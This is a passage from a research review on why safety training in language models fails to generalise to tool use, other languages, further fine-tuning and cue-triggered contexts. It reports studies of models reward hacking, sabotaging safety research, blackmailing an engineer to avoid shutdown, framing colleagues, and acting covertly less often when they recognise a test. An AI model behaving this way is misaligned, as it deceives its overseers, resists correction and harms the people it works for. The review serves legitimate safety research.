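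Another test had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in the user's voice, a kind of text that post-training doesn't normally teach a model to write. The message said that a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with mass poisoning. The model wrote the result that led to the probability problem 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. So training on the Assistant's turns had changed what the model wrote in the user's turn.

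Without the usual chat markers, a model can stop behaving like the Assistant but keep some of its refusals. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without these markers, it continued the text with the metadata of a programming notebook, as a base model might. Yet Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models strongly resist writing some extremely harmful content even when the markers are missing.

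The essay doesn't claim that the character explains all of a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a model that developers train to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a character who lies about knowing of them, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, each character is coherent but the system's behaviour depends on context, much as it does in the mixtures of conditional policies. Marks and colleagues also expect that much larger post-training runs could teach behaviour that has little to do with any character from pretraining, though they had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025.

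Marks and colleagues attribute some strange behaviour, such as a model contradicting itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, to a failed attempt to play the Assistant. That may be correct, but the theory is hard to refute because the same explanation could cover many other failures. Developers nonetheless try to shape a model's character. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* says the aim is a stable persona that underlies every conversation, and notes that little public research on the practice existed by mid-2026.

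### What each view predicts

The coverage argument leaves behaviour outside the training prompts open. The other views make more specific predictions.

| View | In an unfamiliar setting | After an answer starts badly | After a little further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional policies | Refusals may disappear when the cues from training are missing | No specific prediction | Behaviour improves in the trained setting and may worsen in others |
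| Shallow safety training | Refusals hold if the answer still opens with one | The model continues much like its base model | Refusals weaken quickly if the opening tokens change |
| Elasticity | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | Behaviour moves back towards pretraining, faster in larger models |
| A selected character | Refusals carry over | The model continues, because a character who has begun to help will probably go on | The effect depends on what the examples suggest about the character |

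Two of the views lead to the same prediction about answers that start badly, so Qi and colleagues' results don't help us choose between them. The insecure-code experiments are more informative because the same code had very different effects on the model's other behaviour depending on whether it was explicitly requested. The character view gives a reason to expect this difference, unlike the argument from dataset size. However, the character view doesn't explain why the fall in Ji and colleagues' experiments was steeper after more pretraining.

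The character view and the conditional-policy view differ most in their predictions for unfamiliar settings. If a model that learned to refuse in English chat also refuses when it uses tools or answers in Swahili, that supports the character view, provided the developer had not trained the model in those settings.

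## Safety behaviour in agent tasks, other languages and after further training

### From written refusals to tool calls

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals learned in chat carry over to tool use, using 384 sets of matching harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each model first answered a request in ordinary chat, then received a version with functions for tasks such as changing a student's grade or making a wire transfer. Fixed rules classed a function call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected patient data or left out a required approval.

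One column of the table shows how often each model refused requests in chat. The others show the share of those refused requests that led to an unsafe call once tools were available, under three kinds of system prompt.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, neutral prompt | Unsafe call, safety reminders | Unsafe call, encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
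| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

How often a model refused in chat did not reliably predict how safely it used tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was much more likely to then make an unsafe tool call. Safety reminders reduced unsafe calls for every model, though Qwen's rate was still 39 per cent. Command R7B appears safest partly because it seldom used tools. It made calls for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

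The requests in the tool setting also named the tools, so the wording changed along with the format. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) kept the requests and the model fixed and added only what an agent normally receives: a role description, instructions for using tools and a list of the tools. The refusal rate fell from 58 to 3 per cent, so a change of format alone can reduce refusals.

Gupta and colleagues also found an activation pattern in the networks that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in chat. This signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and in all five a weaker signal was associated with more unsafe calls. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 90 per cent of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13 to 34 per cent of the other models', mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The weaker signal therefore explains only part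 of the failure. The experiment stopped at the first response and never carried out the calls, so it doesn't show how the models would behave over a long task.

Training on written refusals can still reduce harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models to refuse in text, with no tool calls in the training data, and then tested them on 296 new kinds of harmful request. Harmful tool calls fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo 12B, 54.8 in Hermes 3 and 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. All three models handled the harmless requests in the test as before. In Llama 3.2 3B, the same training also reduced harmless tool use. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences between models may partly reflect chance.

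### Reward hacking and chat-based safety training

In RL on coding tasks, a model can pass the automatic tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports that models that learned to do this went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, although the reward depended only on passing the tests.

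Anthropic then gave such models RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, this eliminated the misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some agent tests. This resembles the chat-only policy in the earlier example of refusals with tools, except that here the safety training had some effect outside chat.

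The remedies Anthropic found effective included preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. During RL, inoculation prompting adds a statement to the system prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to exploit them, but it is not being deceptive when its instructions permit this, so the training is less likely to make it deceptive more generally. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the method reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in tests without the special prompt, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. A variant that added the permission to finished transcripts and then used SFT did not prevent the misalignment.

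Outside researchers have had mixed results with inoculation. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests contained deliberate mistakes, so an honest solution would fail. They placed the model in other scenarios, including one where it could frame a colleague for misconduct, and combined the results in a misalignment score. Models that had learned to hack became clearly more misaligned. With an inoculation prompt, models that hacked scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. But they also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models it tested.

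The researchers hoped to inoculate a model before RL began, so it would be protected even if a later developer didn't use the special prompt. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even in debates and under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. A model can therefore consistently express a belief that does not control what it learns from later training.

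Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an existing one. In another experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical positions, and models that then learned to reward hack adopted those positions.

### Training on reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this in Claude. The researchers first considered three possible causes: safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by mistake, other training might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on behaviour learned in pretraining.

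Anthropic now thinks a gap in its safety data was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. When it trained Claude 4, nearly all of that data consisted of chat without tools. Improving the safety data reduced the misbehaviour, and so did further RL, which would be surprising if RL were the source. *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the research, reports that a scaled-down run of the company's post-training lowered the rate of misbehaviour only slightly and stopped helping early on. This is a developer's explanation of behaviour in fictional tests, and it doesn't establish why an agent might exceed its permissions in real use.

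Kutasov and colleagues compared ways of closing the gap by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets. They measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios with answers that also reason about ethics | 3% |
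| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewriting step | 19% |

Every example in the first two datasets showed the model resisting temptation, but the researchers produced the answers differently. For the second dataset, they used a system prompt that encouraged the model to think about honesty, rules and human oversight, then removed the prompt before training. These answers contained more reasoning about why the harmful option was wrong, and training on them worked much better.

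The advice dataset gives stronger evidence of generalisation because it differs more from the test. In it, a user describes a dilemma and the model explains what the user should do, without acting or using tools itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this material worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test, and it led to better results in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

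These results support giving reasons, but they don't isolate the effect of doing so. In the final rewriting step, Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document that describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Removing this step raised the misbehaviour rate from 1 to 19 per cent. But the step could have made the advice more accurate and consistent as well as better explained, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these improvements mattered most. All the datasets also consisted of examples, so the experiment compared examples with good explanations to examples without them.

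Anthropic has also taught principles through documents instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on texts about the constitution and on stories, not about blackmail, in which an AI behaves admirably, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In tests on a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later RL on harmlessness. Anthropic explains this approach in its work on "model spec midtraining", a stage of training on such documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. Example answers can fit several principles, so a model may not learn from them which one to apply in a new situation.

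These documents succeeded where Jose and Stastny's had failed, but they had a different aim. They gave the model a fuller description of a good character, while Jose and Stastny's were meant to stop it associating a particular act with a bad character. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to reward hack. Jose and Stastny also cite Korbak and colleagues (2026), who found that the benefits of similar documents often disappeared after further post-training and did not extend to more realistic tests.

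Kutasov and colleagues also made RL more varied by adding tool descriptions and more complicated system prompts to ordinary chat-based safety tasks. The tools didn't help with the tasks, and the users' requests stayed the same. The model still improved somewhat faster on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios, which suggests that part of the original failure came from the unfamiliar format.

### When a model recognises the test

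In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult rules against covert actions before acting. Covert actions include withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. In tests that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. This low rate is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside a test, which was uncertain in this study.

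After the training, the models also reasoned more often that they were being tested. Further experiments indicated that this awareness made covert actions less common, so some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

For example, suppose that a model acts covertly 0.1 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 5 per cent otherwise. If it recognises half of all tests, its measured rate is 2.55 per cent. If training raises recognition to 95 per cent and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to about 0.35 per cent, while the rate in real use stays at 5 per cent. The study doesn't show that its whole effect arose this way, but the test results alone can't rule it out.

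Barzdukas and colleagues cite reports of a related problem, in which models reason about how a grader is likely to score them and act accordingly. More realistic tests would help, but models may also get better at recognising them.

### From English to other languages

Safety training relies heavily on English, so a request in another language also changes the conditions. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews earlier findings, including those of a 2024 paper by Deng and colleagues. In their tests of what are now older models, requests in languages with little available text were about three times as likely to lead to harmful content as requests in widely used languages, even when the user was not trying to get round the safeguards.

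A more recent evaluation, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found smaller differences, with safeguards in other languages tending to be slightly weaker than in English. The difference depended on the type of harm, and protection was strongest against violations of intellectual property. Human annotators checked the answers and overruled the automatic judge when they disagreed with it. In most languages, refusals generally included a reason or suggested an ethical alternative.

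The two findings are compatible if the gap depends mainly on how much a language appears in training. An average over several widely used languages is weak evidence about a language such as Somali. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares how often open models refuse the same undisguised harmful requests in English and Somali. A native speaker checked a sample of the automatic judge's labels.

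*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) provides some evidence about what goes wrong inside the models. It compares their internal representations of harmful requests in different languages. Literal translations and versions adapted to the local culture were represented similarly, but both were only weakly connected to the representations associated with safety in English. A model may therefore represent two requests in one language as related without processing either as it would the English version. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the weak connection causes harmful answers.

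*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that poor language skills can also distort a safety test. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests in English and 50 in another language, where 25 of its 50 answers are unintelligible. A test that counts refusals would report a gap of 30 percentage points, but the model would give 25 usable harmful answers in that language and 20 in English, a gap of only 5 points. To avoid this problem, the paper compares the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed answers instead of asking it to write its own. But users receive written answers, so a complete evaluation needs both kinds of test.

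Separate programs that screen requests and answers don't fully solve the problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that one recent screening model covers 119 languages, but that such models rely substantially on machine translations of English safety data. Translating English examples of abuse won't add insults that exist only in the other language.

### After harmless fine-tuning

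Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant, and this can weaken its safety training even when none of the new data is harmful. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) cites several studies that found this in chat models. Harmless data did less damage than data chosen to cause harm, and some harmless examples did more damage than others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites Rim and colleagues, who found that harmless fine-tuning increased harmful responses by about 6.5 per cent in models that use all their weights for every token.

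This resembles the forgetting described earlier, since data without harmful requests give the model no direct reason to keep its refusals.

Plaut expected the same weakening in agents but found that most of the effect of safety training remained. The tests used 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests were legitimate but could cause harm if the agent acted carelessly. For example, one user asks the agent to free up disk space without saying which files matter, and another wants to change a patient's medication without stating the new dose. A safe agent would look for more information or ask before acting.

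The four models chosen for the experiment had been through their developers' safety training, but they scored poorly from the start because they tended to act at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore trained them with DPO to prefer safe behaviour, and then trained them again to prefer helpful behaviour. To measure how much safety remained, Plaut used

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

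Plaut found that, on average, 84 per cent of the gain from safety training survived when models also had helpfulness training. For example, if safety training alone gave a score of 2.0 and helpfulness training alone gave 1.0, a model that had both would score 1.84.

The experiment's design may have made it easier for the safe behaviour to persist. In the second stage, the reference model for DPO was the safety-trained model, so the objective penalised the agent for moving away from its safe behaviour. Plaut set β, which controls the strength of this penalty, to 0.05 and 0.1, and a much weaker penalty might have preserved less. The second stage also used the same kinds of tasks as the first, whereas a company might fine-tune on data that contain no risky situations. Plaut suggests that the behaviour may also have persisted because safe and helpful behaviour overlap in these tasks.

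Across all the training sequences, models with higher safety scores still had lower helpfulness scores. The training data included agents that did well on both, often by gathering information and then offering the user clear options, but the models did not learn to do this even when trained for safety and helpfulness at once.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also make a model malicious. Betley and colleagues (2025) found this effect in GPT-4o in the insecure-code experiments mentioned earlier, and named it emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight unrelated questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

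Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the copies completed 240 sentences. This comparison separates the effect of the security flaws from the general effect of fine-tuning. They reproduced the result for GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B were affected in both training runs, and three others in one run.

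Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters, which suggests that larger models are more susceptible. But the training data also matter, and a smaller model that resists one dataset may still be affected by another. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3 32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but gave misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time after training on bad medical advice.

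The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the models had largely learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90 per cent of the task and showed no significant loss of alignment. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. However, a small loss could have gone undetected. One early checkpoint of Qwen3 235B behaved much like the fully trained model when they tested it with adversarial prompts, so stopping early may sometimes hide the problem without removing it.

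Researchers have not settled why narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three kinds of explanation:

- Training strengthens a malicious persona that the model already represents. This is the view of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), and it fits the idea of post-training as the selection of a character.
- The model responds to the intention that the examples imply. This would explain why insecure code had a different effect when the prompts asked for it.
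- The training process itself favours a broad change over a narrow one.

These explanations can overlap, since a model may infer bad intentions from the examples by drawing on a persona from pretraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the starting model influences where the misbehaviour appears, but it doesn't show whether the relevant feature is a persona.

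Emergent misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured amount changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers. The usual score also doesn't separate malice from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a handful of good examples could restore a misaligned model almost at once, but then found that differences in answer length explained most of this. With the lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Emergent misalignment is real in some large models, but its size in any one experiment may depend on incidental features of the data.

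### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Developers have proposed several ways to prevent or reverse emergent misalignment, such as mixing harmless examples with the bad ones or adding harmless training afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether these remedies remove the misbehaviour or confine it to certain contexts. They asked the usual questions with and without a cue that resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to answer inside a Python template. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

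| Training | Model | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users had requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

With even a small share of harmless chat in its training data, the model looked safe in the ordinary test but behaved much worse when a prompt contained the cue. If one in 50 real user prompts contained such a cue, the model trained on 20 per cent insecure code would give a misaligned answer about once in 220 prompts. A test of ordinary questions would find almost none of these answers. Harmless training after the insecure code worked far better but did not eliminate the effect.

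The last row qualifies the earlier finding that requested insecure code is harmless. The cue was a prompt that, like the training prompts, mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, so the result may not hold for other models.

Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that presented this as expected behaviour. Given the same prompt after training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 per cent of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a related experiment with DeepSeek V3.1, the rate under the repeated prompt was 18.4 per cent after training on answers from a model that had not reasoned first, and 3.1 per cent when the training data included the reasoning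 behind each answer. In some other experiments, harmless system prompts that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt also brought the misbehaviour back.

These differences may help explain Anthropic's better results with inoculation. In RL, a model learns from its own answers, and Anthropic's models also reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that reward hacking is also less strongly associated with malice than some of the behaviour they trained. Their experiments used small-scale fine-tuning and no RL, so they can't show how much misbehaviour cues can still trigger in a commercial model.

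The results fit a mixture of conditional policies better than a single character that behaves the same way everywhere. When the cue was present, though, the model's misbehaviour was as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment, and included extreme views and dangerous advice on subjects unrelated to the cue. The model may therefore have learned in training when to adopt a malicious character. Such cues are easiest to find for a developer who knows which training examples were bad, but that developer could have removed the examples before training.
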